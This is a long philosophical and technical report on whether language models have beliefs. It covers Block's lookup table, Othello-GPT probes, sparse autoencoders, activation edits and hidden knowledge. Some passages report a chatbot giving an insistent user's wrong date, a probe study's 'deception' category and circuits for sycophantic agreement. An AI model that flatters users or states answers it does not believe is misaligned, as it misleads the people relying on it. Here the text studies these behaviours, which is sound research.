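An interpretationist who insists that no machine could behave like a believer without the right internal workings can still treat behavior as excellent evidence of belief. But she concedes that it may be good evidence only because, in this universe, nothing without those workings could behave that way. If believing something consists in being interpretable as believing it, the imaginary machine that lacks them should count as a believer too.

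Some philosophers accept that Block's machine thinks. Cameron (2013), in *Aliens, Dreams and Strange Machines*, holds that a being has a thought if and only if someone could interpret it as having that thought, given enough evidence from its actual situation or a suitable alternative one. She agrees that the machine is a thinker on this account, and argues that the intuition that it doesn't think can be discredited.

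McDermott gives a reason to doubt that intuition. Suppose scientists have a program that models Aunt Bertha's mind well enough to have beliefs. Programmers often speed up a program by computing results in advance and storing them. If the scientists did this for every possible conversation, they would end up with Block's table without anyone having thought up the replies. McDermott argues that anyone who credits the original program with mental states should also credit the optimized version with them.

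This is a fair challenge, but the thinking arguably took place while the original program was computing the replies. A recording of a piano recital is not itself playing the piano. Anyone who accepts that the machine has beliefs must also accept that its answers need not be connected. If someone changes the entry for a plain question about the Opera House from 1973 to 1960, every other entry stays the same, so the machine will still put the building in the right place on a timeline. Its belief about the date would have to consist of an astronomical number of unconnected entries.

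A third option is to add a limited condition on what goes on inside. Block credits Dennett with suggesting that intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly without an exponential explosion of search. The table fails this condition, because each further message multiplies its size by $10^{15}$. Byrne's *Interpretivism* describes a similar option. If discovering that someone was a hollow shell controlled from Mars would show that he had no beliefs, the ideal interpreter can be told about such facts. Byrne finds it debatable whether the discovery would show this.

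Block replies that adding such a condition means accepting psychologism. He also thinks the condition won't work. Human thinking may only postpone the explosion for long enough to be useful, in which case a strict version of the condition would exclude people. A loose version might count some variant of his machine as intelligent. And a computer that imitated someone by calculating the path of every particle in their body would avoid the explosion, yet Block thinks it arguably wouldn't be intelligent.

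Finally, *Behaviorism and psychologism* argues that Block's machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behavior, not its internal processes. If so, the machine must behave differently from a thinker. An obvious candidate for the difference is that the machine runs out of replies after an hour, but people also stop talking eventually, at the latest when they die. Block points out that saying people *could* go on forever, given unlimited memory and patience, already makes a claim about their internal mechanisms.

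The limited condition seems the best of these replies, though it needs a better basis than size. The table's flaw is that each entry serves only one conversation. An interpretationist could instead require that the same internal resources contribute to many different answers. This requirement would exclude the table for a reason connected with belief, since a person who learns when a building opened can use the date in many different tasks. It might admit the particle simulator, but Block concedes that he has not fully argued against that case.

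Even so, the condition settles only whether a system can have beliefs. The Opera House chatbot would meet it, and its reply would still conflict with the probe. For the probe to help decide *which* belief the chatbot has, an interpretationist must also let internal states help determine what a system believes, as Lewis did with Karl.

### When a network stores everything together

Block's table stores every reply separately, whereas many neural networks store everything they have learned in the same weights. William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon argued in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* (1990) that if human memory works this way, beliefs do not exist.

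They started from how people ordinarily talk about beliefs. People assume that someone can gain or lose one belief at a time, and that a particular belief either does or doesn't lead to a particular action. Suppose Alice had two reasons to go to her office, to send some e-mails and to talk to her research assistant. People assume it's possible that only one of them made her go. So people ordinarily think of beliefs as separate states with separate effects.

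Ramsey, Stich and Garon trained a small network to judge 16 sentences, such as "dogs have fur", as true or false. The network had 16 input units, four units in a middle layer and one output unit. They trained a second network on the same sentences plus "fish have eggs". No unit or weight in either network stood for any one sentence, and the two networks had different weights throughout. They argued that it made no sense to ask whether the network's information about dogs, as opposed to everything else it had learned, caused a given answer.

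An even smaller network, invented for this report, shows how this can happen. It multiplies each of its four inputs by a weight and adds the results. An output of 1 means "true" and −1 means "false".

| Claim | Input | Correct output |
|---|---|---|
| Dogs have fur | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 1 |
| Cats have paws | (1, 1, −1, −1) | 1 |
| Dogs have gills | (1, −1, 1, −1) | −1 |
| Fish have eggs | (1, −1, −1, 1) | 1 |

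To store a true claim, the network adds a quarter of its input pattern to the weights, and to store a false one it subtracts a quarter. The weights after three claims and after all four are

$$w_3 = \tfrac{1}{4}(1,\, 3,\, -1,\, 1), \qquad w_4 = \tfrac{1}{4}(2,\, 2,\, -2,\, 2)$$

Both sets of weights give the right answers for the first three claims. Yet learning about fish changed every weight, and all of them contribute to the answer about dogs' fur.

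An interpretationist can reply that when people ordinarily talk about beliefs, they make no claim about how a brain or a network stores them. Wittgenstein, whom Cameron quotes, asked why there shouldn't be a psychological regularity with no corresponding physiological regularity. If someone reliably says that dogs have fur, buys a brush for her dog and warns a friend with allergies, she believes that dogs have fur, however her brain produces that behavior. Dennett also holds that a pattern in what she does is enough for her to have the belief.

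This reply works well for storage but less well for Alice. If either reason alone would have sent her to the office, knowing what she would have done without one of them doesn't show which one she acted on. An interpretationist can look for subtler signs, such as whether she sat down at her computer or went looking for her assistant. If there are none, he has to say there is no fact about which reason she acted on. That doesn't seem hard to accept, since people often can't tell which of two good reasons they acted on.

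The argument also doesn't show that a network with shared weights lacks separate beliefs. Subtracting a quarter of (1, 1, 1, 1) from $w_4$ drops the small network's output for "dogs have fur" to 0 and leaves its other three answers unchanged. So a researcher can remove one claim even though no single weight holds it. The other answers stay the same only because the four patterns are at right angles to one another. In a network whose patterns overlap, removing one claim would disturb others, so beliefs can be more or less separate, and experiments can measure how separate they are.

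### Looking for a dumb process

In *Real sparks of artificial intelligence and the importance of inner interpretability*, Grzankowski (2024) uses Block's machine to argue that researchers should look inside language models. He criticizes a study by Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft, who gave GPT-4 tasks inspired by psychology and found "sparks" of general intelligence in its answers.

Grzankowski has two objections to judging a model by its behavior. First, when a child passes a test designed for adults, there is good reason to think that the child's brain is doing something similar to an adult's, because biologists know a great deal about how the two are related. The same goes, to a lesser extent, for a crow that bends straw to fish food out of a bottle. We have no such background knowledge to support the inference for a language model, which runs on different hardware and was trained on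 a large part of the internet. Second, a model might produce intelligent answers by an unintelligent method, as Block's machine does.

For a positive standard, Grzankowski turns to Dretske's idea that a system must use a state *because* of what it indicates. For example, an animal might learn to reach up whenever it is in a state that indicates ripe fruit overhead, because doing so gets it fed. Grzankowski thinks that training could give a language model such states without an engineer designing them.

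He then looks at a circuit that Wang and colleagues traced in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model. When a sentence about John and Mary going shopping breaks off at "John gave a bottle of milk to", the model continues with "Mary". The circuit identifies the names in the sentence, discards any that appears twice, and outputs the one that is left. Grzankowski calls this a dumb process because it doesn't use the fact that people rarely give things to themselves, or any other fact about giving.

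Cappelen and Dever criticize arguments that describe a system's mechanism and conclude that the system is "just" that mechanism. A hundred-dollar bill is dyed linen and cotton, but it is also worth a hundred dollars. Grzankowski's argument does more than describe a mechanism. He says what a competent process would have to take into account and finds that the circuit leaves it out.

However, we should also be able to detect this dumb process from the outside. For example, the right continuation of "After John and Mary went to the shops, John was thirsty, so the owner gave a bottle of milk to" is "John", but a circuit that discards repeated names would favor "Mary". Investigators likewise exposed Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic, by having people who didn't know the answers ask the questions. Hans had been reading the questioners' body language. In both cases, knowing the mechanism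 mainly helps predict mistakes, and a behavioral interpretationist can welcome that help.

Grzankowski's example of two mortgage models comes closer to Block's case. Both models turn down every Hispanic American applicant. One does so because it represents the applicants' ethnicity, the other because of an odd, financially irrelevant property that all of these applicants, and no others, happen to have. Grzankowski considers both models unacceptable but only the first bigoted. Their decisions are the same for every actual applicant, but would probably differ for an imaginary applicant who had the odd property and was not Hispanic. The models would have identical dispositions only if it were impossible to have one property without the other, and it would then be much harder to say what made the properties different.

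### Othello without a board

Researchers have found more than a shortcut in Othello-GPT, the game-playing network described earlier. In Othello, a player places a disc to trap a line of the opponent's discs between it and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change color. Whether a move is legal can therefore depend on the color of discs several squares away, which may have changed many times. Li and colleagues trained the network to predict the next move from lists of moves such as "F5 D6 C3", without giving it the rules or any description of the board. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that there are far too many possible games for the network to have memorized them.

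Li and colleagues also tested this. They trained a version of the network only on games that began with three of the four possible opening moves, then tested it on games that began with the fourth. It predicted an illegal move only about 0.02% of the time, even though a table of its training games would have contained no games with that opening to look up.

The probes that recovered the board with an error rate of 1.7% were small neural networks. Simpler linear probes did much worse, so it remained possible that the neural networks were working out the board themselves. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg later found the reason, as Grzankowski reports. The network records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, and not whether it is black or white. Let $m$ be 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let $t$ be 1 if Black is about to move and −1 if White is. The disc's color,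 with 1 for black and −1 for white, is then

$$c = m \times t$$

A linear probe computes $w_1 m + w_2 t + b$, and no choice of weights makes this positive for every black disc and negative for every white one. There are two ways for a disc to be black and two ways for it to be white. In each case the two scores add up to $2b$, so $b$ would have to be both positive and negative. Linear probes worked well once researchers used them to classify discs as "mine" or "yours" instead of black or white. A linear probe is too simple to work out the rules of Othello, so this is good evidence that the network had already computed the board.

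Li and colleagues' edits, described earlier, showed that the network uses this information. They worked even for positions that no legal game could produce. Judged against the altered board, the network made an average of about 2.6 errors per position before the edit and about 0.1 after it.

However, Adam Karvonen, Can Rager and two colleagues reported in 2024, in *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, that the network computes the state of the board largely through many separate rules, each covering a small area. For example, one rule might be that if someone has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then the disc on B4 has probably been flipped. Nothing in the network seems to correspond to the simple general rule for flipping discs.

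The network's use of local rules doesn't by itself show that it lacks a belief about the board. People also recognize faces and judge distances using many rough cues, and still form beliefs about who is there and how far away they are. How the network gets from those rules to legal moves matters more. The rules might produce a record of the board that the network then uses, or they might lead straight from past moves to legal ones, with the board that researchers can read inside the network as a by-product.

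| Test | Expected result for a belief about the board | Expected result for a substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Edit one disc inside the network | Every prediction that depends on that disc changes | Few predictions change, or only those for nearby squares |
| Switch off some local rules | The board reading goes wrong, and the predicted moves fit the wrong board | The predicted moves go wrong while the board reading stays right |
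| Compare positions with different discs but the same legal moves | The network can use the difference in another task | The network treats the positions alike |
| Train the network briefly to say who is ahead | It learns quickly by using the board it already has | It needs about as much training as a new network |

The existing edits favor a belief on the first test, but a result from Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, is evidence against one on the third. They trained Othello models further to output the whole board. The boards were often wrong but allowed the same legal moves as the correct ones. This suggests that such models track the board mainly to the extent that the next move requires.

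A behavioral interpretationist may object to the tests that alter the network, because an edited network is a different system and its behavior doesn't directly reveal the dispositions of the original. Suppose two networks predict exactly the same moves in every possible game, one by using an internal record of the board and the other by computing legal moves directly from past moves. On the behavioral view they have the same beliefs, whereas for Fodor only the first could have beliefs about where the discs are.

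In this case, behavior gives an interpreter little evidence about which beliefs to ascribe. If all a network does is predict legal moves, "it believes that D3 is legal" predicts its behavior as well as "it believes that a black disc is on D5". The interpreter would have more reason to ascribe beliefs about discs if the network could also count them, say who was ahead and explain why a move was illegal. A network without any record of the board would need a separate set of rules for each of these tasks, and the more tasks it could do, the closer it would come to Block's table.

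## Whether internal findings can be read without relying on behavior

A researcher can't tell what an internal state means from its numbers alone. In the toy example, she couldn't interpret the activation (1, 1) until she compared it with activations for statements whose truth she already knew. If researchers need behavior to find out what internal states mean, internal findings may seem unable to overrule behavior.

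### Where an internal finding gets its meaning

Azaria and Mitchell took the labels for most of their training statements from tables of facts, so the labels did not depend on the model's behavior. But the labels show only which statements are true. To treat a probe trained on these labels as a measure of what the model believes, a researcher must also assume that the model knows most of these facts, and the usual evidence for this is that it answers correctly when asked plainly. Chen and colleagues built in this assumption by keeping only questions that the model had answered correctly.

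Researchers judge an intervention by its effect on the model's output. Marks and Tegmark, for example, counted an intervention as successful when it moved the model's label from FALSE toward TRUE.

Researchers name a feature in a sparse autoencoder by collecting the passages that activate it most strongly and having a person or another language model describe what they have in common. The description can be wrong. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found a feature that identified Italian places almost perfectly, though GPT-4o had described it as responding to the names of researchers and scientific authors. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, recommend treating such a description as a hypothesis and testing it on new passages, including passages that nearly fit the description.

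So interpreting internal findings depends partly on the model's behavior and partly on facts about the world and about the text it reads. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, argue that internal structure explains something only once researchers have confirmed its role by its effects on the whole system's behavior. This requirement is reasonable, but it doesn't specify which behavior counts as confirmation. Researchers could use thousands of answers to plain questions to establish what a probe measures, and the probe's reading could then conflict with one answer the model gives to an insistent user.

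### Belief and acceptance

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, raise a harder problem, using the philosopher Michael Bratman's distinction between believing a claim and accepting it. Accepting a claim means treating it as settled for some purpose, whether or not one believes it. For example, a caterer may believe that about 35 of the 40 people invited to a party will come, but accept that all 40 will come when she orders the food. If she had to bet on the number, she would still say 35.

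Acceptances can meet much of what Herrmann and Levinstein's standards require. The caterer uses what she accepts to decide how many chairs to hire, keeps the rest of her plan consistent with it, and could accept claims about any other subject. Accuracy on simple facts doesn't help much to distinguish belief from acceptance either, because people usually accept the simple facts they believe. Friedman and Duede conclude that many internal states will pass both the tests for belief and the tests for acceptance.

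Philosophers distinguish belief from acceptance by what makes each change. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay the same across contexts, whereas acceptances vary with the practical stakes. To tell them apart, a researcher therefore has to vary the evidence and the stakes and observe the effects. Training a probe on sentences labeled true or false varies neither, and Friedman and Duede regard designing a suitable training set as a research problem in itself.

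In the Opera House case, the chatbot may have accepted the user's date to keep the conversation friendly. But the state the probe reads could also be an acceptance, such as what the model treats as settled when it answers factual questions.

Friedman and Duede support their case with a neuroscience example from John Krakauer and colleagues. Weakly electric fish find objects in the dark by sensing distortions in an electric field they produce. Researchers had studied the fish by applying signals to the whole body. When they watched the fish catch prey, they realized that signals of that kind were mainly for communication and that prey produced much narrower ones. They then applied narrow signals and discovered a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed. The example is good evidence that behavior can show researchers what to look for inside a system. But the mechanism was still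 an internal discovery, and watching the fish hunt would not have revealed it without the experiments.

### Varying the conversation

As an alternative, Friedman and Duede propose studying what models do across many kinds of conversation. Researchers can vary a model's training, its standing instructions, the prompts, the tools it can use, and how much of the earlier conversation it can still read. Researchers should also aim for severe tests, which a false hypothesis would almost certainly fail.

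One of their examples is an experiment by Geng and colleagues, who asked models for their views on political and moral questions and gave them related choices. For example, they might ask a model whether governments should ban single-use plastics, then have it choose between disposable and reusable cutlery. Some models then debated the question or faced attempts to persuade them, while others only read about it. When Geng and colleagues repeated the questions and choices, the models' stated views had shifted significantly and their choices had shifted to match.

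Friedman and Duede point out that anyone can report this result without deciding whether models have beliefs. That makes the result useful for deciding when to trust a model, but it doesn't establish what the model believes. A model that now chooses the plastic fork may have changed its belief, or it may have accepted the other side's view only for the rest of the conversation. They also concede that a finding from one kind of context may not hold in another.

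Their argument is a good objection to probes tested on only one kind of sentence. It doesn't show that only behavior can separate belief from acceptance, because researchers can also take internal readings while they vary the evidence and the stakes.

Suppose an AI agent plans museum visits and has to choose between an exhibition upstairs, which the visitor can reach only by elevator, and a smaller one on the ground floor. Its evidence that the elevator works is either this morning's status page or an old guidebook. The visitor either lives next door and can come back tomorrow, or has flown in for the day. Compared with the ground floor, going upstairs gains 1 if the elevator works and loses $c$ if it doesn't. If $z$ is the agent's credence that the elevator works, it should send the visitor upstairs when

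$$z > c(1-z), \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad z > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

Let $c$ be 1 for the neighbor and 9 for the traveler, so the thresholds are 0.5 and 0.9. Suppose the status page justifies a credence of 0.95 and the guidebook justifies 0.70. The last two columns give the expected reading of an internal state for "the elevator works", depending on whether the state is a belief or an acceptance.

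| Evidence | Visitor | Sensible plan | Reading if the state is a belief | Reading if it is an acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status page | Neighbor | Upstairs | 0.95 | High |
| Status page | Traveler | Upstairs | 0.95 | High |
| Guidebook | Neighbor | Upstairs | 0.70 | High |
| Guidebook | Traveler | Ground floor | 0.70 | Low |

The researchers can't distinguish belief from acceptance by the plans alone, because anyone with a credence of 0.70 should become more cautious when a mistake would have worse consequences. So they ask a separate copy of the agent how likely this elevator is to be working, as part of a survey of the city's elevators. The answer should be the same for both visitors, since neither visitor's plans affect the elevator. The internal state behaves like a belief if its reading also stays the same, and like an acceptance if its reading falls for the traveler while the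 survey answer stays at 0.70.

Editing the agent's internal states provides a further test. Weakening a belief that the elevator works should change both the plan and the survey answer, while weakening an acceptance that it works should change only the plan. The agent might have both kinds of state, in which case the experiment could show which is which.

### Interpretability as a way of experimenting

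*Interaction, not Dissection* goes further than Friedman and Duede in rethinking what internal methods are for. It argues that researchers should use interpretability methods to manipulate a model and study how it responds, and should stop trying to map its internal states and assign contents to them. On this view, lowering a state in the museum agent is one more experimental condition, like changing the visitor.

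This describes edits well, since an edit reveals nothing until someone looks at what the model does next. It describes probes less well, because a researcher who only records activations hasn't manipulated anything. The proposal also leaves out a useful kind of explanation. If lowering one state changed the agent's plan, its survey answer and its advice to a repair company, a natural explanation would be that all three depended on that state's information about the elevator. That explanation assigns content to the state and predicts the results of experiments nobody has run yet.

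### How probes can learn the task themselves

Even researchers who accept that internal states have contents can easily misidentify them. As with the Othello board, a powerful probe may work out the answer itself. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (2019) gave every word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. A probe can predict these labels only by memorizing each word's label. They compared this control task with a real task, identifying parts of speech, using activations from ELMo, an early language model. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

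| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes are almost equally accurate, but the neural network probe would have done nearly as well on meaningless labels. Comparing selectivity can also change which layer seems to represent a property better. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but considerably more selective on the second.

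Researchers now design controls for the particular shortcut they suspect. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict which activations from a model's written reasoning will help it recover an answer when copied into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning help more often, so a probe might predict well just by detecting position. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among activations from the same position. All 50 real probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in another, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

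According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, high selectivity indicates that the activations encode the property. That conclusion is too strong for truth, because a probe that detects how widely people accept a claim could also beat a control with random labels. A better control would shuffle the true and false labels among claims that are equally widely accepted. A probe that relied on acceptance alone would then do no better with the real labels than with the shuffled ones.

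### Edits that work by an unintended route

An edit can change the output in the intended way without using the mechanism that normally produces it. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show this with a network that copies a number $x$ from input to output. It has three internal units:

$$h = (x,\ 0,\ x), \qquad \text{output} = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3 = x$$

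Only the third unit carries information from the input to the output. The first varies with the input but has no connection to the output, and the second could affect the output but is always 0.

Suppose a researcher runs the network on 1 and copies in part of its state from a run on 5, using only the direction (1, 1, 0). The two states are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). They differ by (4, 0, 4), and the part of that difference along (1, 1, 0) is (2, 2, 0). The edited state is therefore (3, 2, 1), and the output is

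$$0 \cdot 3 + 2 \cdot 2 + 1 \cdot 1 = 5$$

The edit used the difference in a disconnected unit to switch on a dormant one. This gives exactly the output the researcher wanted, so she might wrongly conclude that this direction carries the number.

Makelov and colleagues found the same problem in GPT-2 Small when it completed sentences about John and Mary. They trained a direction in one part of the model to change which name the model preferred. Copying the activation along that direction removed 46.7% of the model's preference for the right name, but copying all the activations in that part strengthened the preference by 8%. Removing the portion of the direction that had no connection to the output reduced the effect to 13.5%. A direction elsewhere, where earlier circuit analysis had located the relevant signal, kept most of its effect after the same removal, falling from 140.7% to 127.5%.

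It is also a mistake to assume that a larger effect is better evidence. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, prove that if someone divides a state into parts at right angles, the effects of copying the parts add up approximately to the effect of copying the whole:

$$\text{effect of the whole} \approx \text{effect of the part} + \text{effect of the rest}$$

In a small model judging movie reviews, editing the state along one learned direction changed the output three times as much as copying the whole state did. The formula implies that the rest of the state pushes the output back by about twice the effect of the full copy. Much of the direction's excess effect came from training that rewarded larger effects. When Tanyel and Ayvaz trained directions to match a target effect instead, most of the excess disappeared. They recommend comparing the effect of any learned edit with the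 effect of copying the whole state.

This worry applies less to Marks and Tegmark's most effective truth direction, because they computed it from average activations without rewarding any effect on the output. They would still need to check for a dormant route.

In both networks, the edits changed the output as intended, so the output alone would not have exposed the dormant route. To find it, Makelov and colleagues had to compare these edits with others and examine the connections inside the networks. Researchers judge interventions partly by behavior, but further internal evidence can correct that judgment, as it did here.

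### Too many circuits

Several circuits can explain the same behavior, which is a problem for circuit analysis. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny network to output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs was 1. One way to compute this is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Another is to check whether only the first is 1 or only the second is.

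Researchers tested every possible circuit in a neural network and found 85 that reproduced its behavior perfectly. Each circuit allowed an average of about 536 consistent readings of what its units computed, for a total of 45,543 explanations. Widening the hidden layers from two units to five raised the median number of explanations from 38 to 910,000. Requiring the network to respond correctly to interventions didn't guarantee a single explanation either, since two different algorithms passed that test.

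The number of explanations fell when Méloux and colleagues trained a network on several tasks at once, up to about four. Language models learn far more tasks than that, so their circuits may be more tightly constrained, but nobody can count every circuit in a large model to check. *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports that the circuits researchers find can change markedly when they paraphrase the prompts. A circuit for sycophantic agreement is therefore better evidence if it survives rewording and predicts the effects of new edits.

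These results are not a reason to rely on behavior alone, because all the competing circuits produce the same behavior. Someone who knew only the inputs and outputs would have even less reason to choose one circuit over another.

### Sparse autoencoders against simple probes

Sparse autoencoders find features without anyone choosing labels in advance. Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether these features made better probes on 113 classification tasks. When they had plenty of training data and chose among several methods for each task, they selected autoencoder features for 14 tasks, but including that option slightly lowered average performance. They also found no overall advantage with scarce, unbalanced or mislabeled data. One feature identified the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English but did only slightly better than guessing after they translated the text into French.

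In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) compared ordinary autoencoders with versions in which they had fixed important parts at or near random values. The restricted versions scored nearly as well on how easily their features could be described (0.87 against 0.90) and on probing (0.69 against 0.72), and about the same on editing (0.73 against 0.72). They also tested autoencoders on artificial data whose true features they knew. In the more realistic setting, three of the four types recovered only 7 to 9% of those features, despite accounting for 71% of the variation in the data.

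Newer designs have not changed this much. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) reports that a new autoencoder design beat older ones clearly on one benchmark but only marginally on Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 tasks. A feature with a plausible name is therefore a reasonable place to start investigating, but by itself it is a poor reason to reject what a model's behavior suggests.

### Calibrating an instrument for belief

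An instrument can still correct the evidence people used to build it. People could first check a thermometer by seeing whether the liquid rose when things felt warmer. But if someone keeps one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then puts both in lukewarm water, the water will feel cool to the first hand and warm to the second. A thermometer gives the same reading beside each hand, and people trust it over what their hands feel.

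Kantamneni and colleagues trained probes, which are classifiers that read a language model's activations, using human labels for whether sentences were grammatical. The probes classified some sentences labeled grammatical as ungrammatical, and most of those sentences really were ungrammatical. The majority judgment of three language models differed from the labels on 25% of 1,000 sentences from the same dataset. The probes matched that majority judgment about as often as the original labels did, so they were useful for finding individual labeling mistakes but no better than the labels overall.

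A classifier can learn the right distinction despite scattered labeling mistakes because those mistakes don't form a simple pattern. But if every label for a certain kind of sentence were wrong, the classifier would probably learn the error too. Labels for belief would have this flaw if researchers treated every reply to an insistent user as sincere.

To calibrate a probe for belief, researchers would need cases in which the model's belief is clear from many kinds of behavior, such as its plain answers, bets, plans and use of tools. These cases should include false beliefs, so that the probe can't succeed by detecting whether a claim is true. They should also include claims that the model accepts only for a particular purpose, with the evidence and stakes varied as in the museum experiment.

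The probe also has to work in the conditions in which researchers will use it. Some truth probes, for example, have failed on negated sentences. For the Opera House case, researchers would have to test the probe on conversations where the user is insistent and the chatbot's later behavior makes clear what it believes.

Finally, different instruments should agree, and their agreement should not come from shared mistakes. Agreement among mercury, alcohol and gas thermometers is convincing because they contain different materials. A probe and an edit that passes Makelov and colleagues' checks could support each other similarly.

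Suppose that researchers have done all this. Interpreting behavior in the usual way gives the right answer about whether a model believes a claim 95% of the time, the probe is right 99% of the time, and their errors are independent. Out of 1,000 claims, they should disagree about

$$1000 \times (0.05 \times 0.99 + 0.95 \times 0.01) = 59$$

The probe is right in about 50 of those 59 cases, or 84%. So when the probe and the behavior conflict, the researchers should usually trust the probe, even though they calibrated it on behavior.

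If the probe disagreed with 600 of the 1,000 behavioral ascriptions, these figures could not all be correct. The researchers would also have lost their main reason for trusting the probe, which was that it agreed with behavior where the model's beliefs seemed clear. They would doubt the probe, as they would doubt a thermometer that read higher in ice than in boiling water.

A behavioral interpretationist will add that the probe is right in those 50 cases only because the model's wider behavior agrees with it. The comparison with thermometers can't settle that dispute, but it does show that we can rely on behavior to establish what an internal finding means and still use the finding to correct particular claims about what the model believes.

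Thermometers can correct whole classes of judgments as well as single ones. Metal feels colder than wood in the same room, but a thermometer shows that they are the same temperature. Similarly, a well-calibrated probe could show that a chatbot's replies to insistent users are generally poor evidence of what it believes, as long as most of its other behavior still supports the probe's readings.

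## When a model encodes an answer it does not give

The Opera House chatbot gave a wrong date after a user had suggested one. Language models also get questions wrong when nobody has suggested an answer, and sometimes a probe can still find the right answer in the model's activations. Azaria and Mitchell's probes classified statements as true or false more accurately than OPT-6.7b did when asked directly. The model may believe the right answer and fail to express it, but there are other explanations.

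### Confident and unconfident disagreements

In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) sorted disagreements between a model's answer and a probe's by how confident each is. In one example, "Is Sting a police officer?", the model gave "yes" a high probability, perhaps because Sting sang in a band called the Police, while the probe favored "no". If the model is confident in a wrong answer and the probe is unsure, they call the disagreement confabulation. If both are confident and the probe is right, they call it "deception", in quotation marks because they don't claim that the model intends anything. They call it heterogeneity when the probe does better on some questions and the model on others.

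They tested two early models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, on three sets of questions. Confident conflicts were rare on two of the sets. They were more common on the third, a collection of short factual claims, but the probe also made more errors there. On science questions with two options, GPT-J's answers were right 84.1% of the time and the probe's 88.6%. A weighted average of their probabilities was right 90.5% of the time, which suggests that each had information the other lacked.

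The comparison also favored the probe because it had been trained on many labeled questions and the models had been trained on none. When Liu and colleagues trained GPT2-XL itself on labeled questions, its answers became more accurate than the probe's on two of the three sets.

### Pushing activations toward truth

Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, tried to improve a model's answers by changing the activations that probes read. They used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. They trained a probe on each attention head of LLaMA-7B and selected the heads with the most accurate probes, 48 in their main setup. Then, each time the model produced a token, they shifted the activation $x$ of each selected head:

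$$x' = x + \alpha\,\sigma\,\theta$$

Here $\theta$ is the direction from the average activation for false answers to the average for true ones, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the head's activations along that direction, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the shift.

They scored models by multiplying the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones, so that a model could not do well by refusing to answer. The intervention raised the score of Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, from 32.5% to 65.1%. In LLaMA-7B, intervening along the truth direction raised the score from 30.5% to 42.3%, while a random direction raised it only to 31.2%, so activations along the truth direction affect what the model writes.

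It is less clear what the direction represents. Values of $\alpha$ from 15 to 20 worked best, and shifts that large probably push a head far outside its normal range. Stronger shifts also made the model reply "I have no comment" more often, so part of the effect may be greater caution. In a comparison that used 5% of the questions, putting a few truthful answers in the prompt, without the intervention, raised LLaMA-7B's score to 49.5%, while the intervention raised it to 43.5%.

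### Ranking right answers above wrong ones

It is easier to recognize a right answer than to come up with one, so a probe that judges given answers has an advantage over a model that has to write its own. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, removed this advantage by scoring the same candidate answers in several ways. They define a model's knowledge of the answer to a question $q$, relative to a scoring method $S$, as

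$$K_q(S) = \frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{(a,\,\tilde a)\in\Omega} \mathbb{1}\left[S(q,a) > S(q,\tilde a)\right]$$

$\Omega$ contains every pair of a correct answer $a$ and a plausible incorrect answer $\tilde a$. The term in the sum is 1 if the correct answer scores higher and 0 otherwise, so $K_q$ is the share of pairs that the method ranks correctly. The full definition also averages over different wordings of the question, but the experiments used one wording to save computation. A model has hidden knowledge if a score based on its internal states gives a clearly higher average $K$ than every external score (one based only on its output probabilities).

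The study used three external scores. The first is the probability that the model writes the answer, and the second adjusts that probability for the answer's length. The third is the probability that the model judges the answer correct when shown it. The internal score comes from a linear probe on the model's activations after it has read the question and the answer.

Gekhman and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B on about 1,700 questions on who a person is married to, which company makes a product, which record label a musician is with and who wrote a book. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question, added the right answer if it was missing, and had another language model mark which answers were correct. The table shows Gemma's scores for "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same name.

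| Candidate | Correct? | Probability of writing it | Probability of judging it correct | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| **$K$** | | **3/8** | **5/8** | **8/8** |

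Pairing each of the two correct answers with each of the four incorrect ones gives eight pairs. When answers are ranked by how likely the model is to write them, "Volvo" ranks above every incorrect answer except "BMW", and "Volvo Buses" ranks above none, so $K$ is 3/8. Adjusting for answer length lowers $K$ to 2/8. The probe ranks the correct answer higher in all eight pairs.

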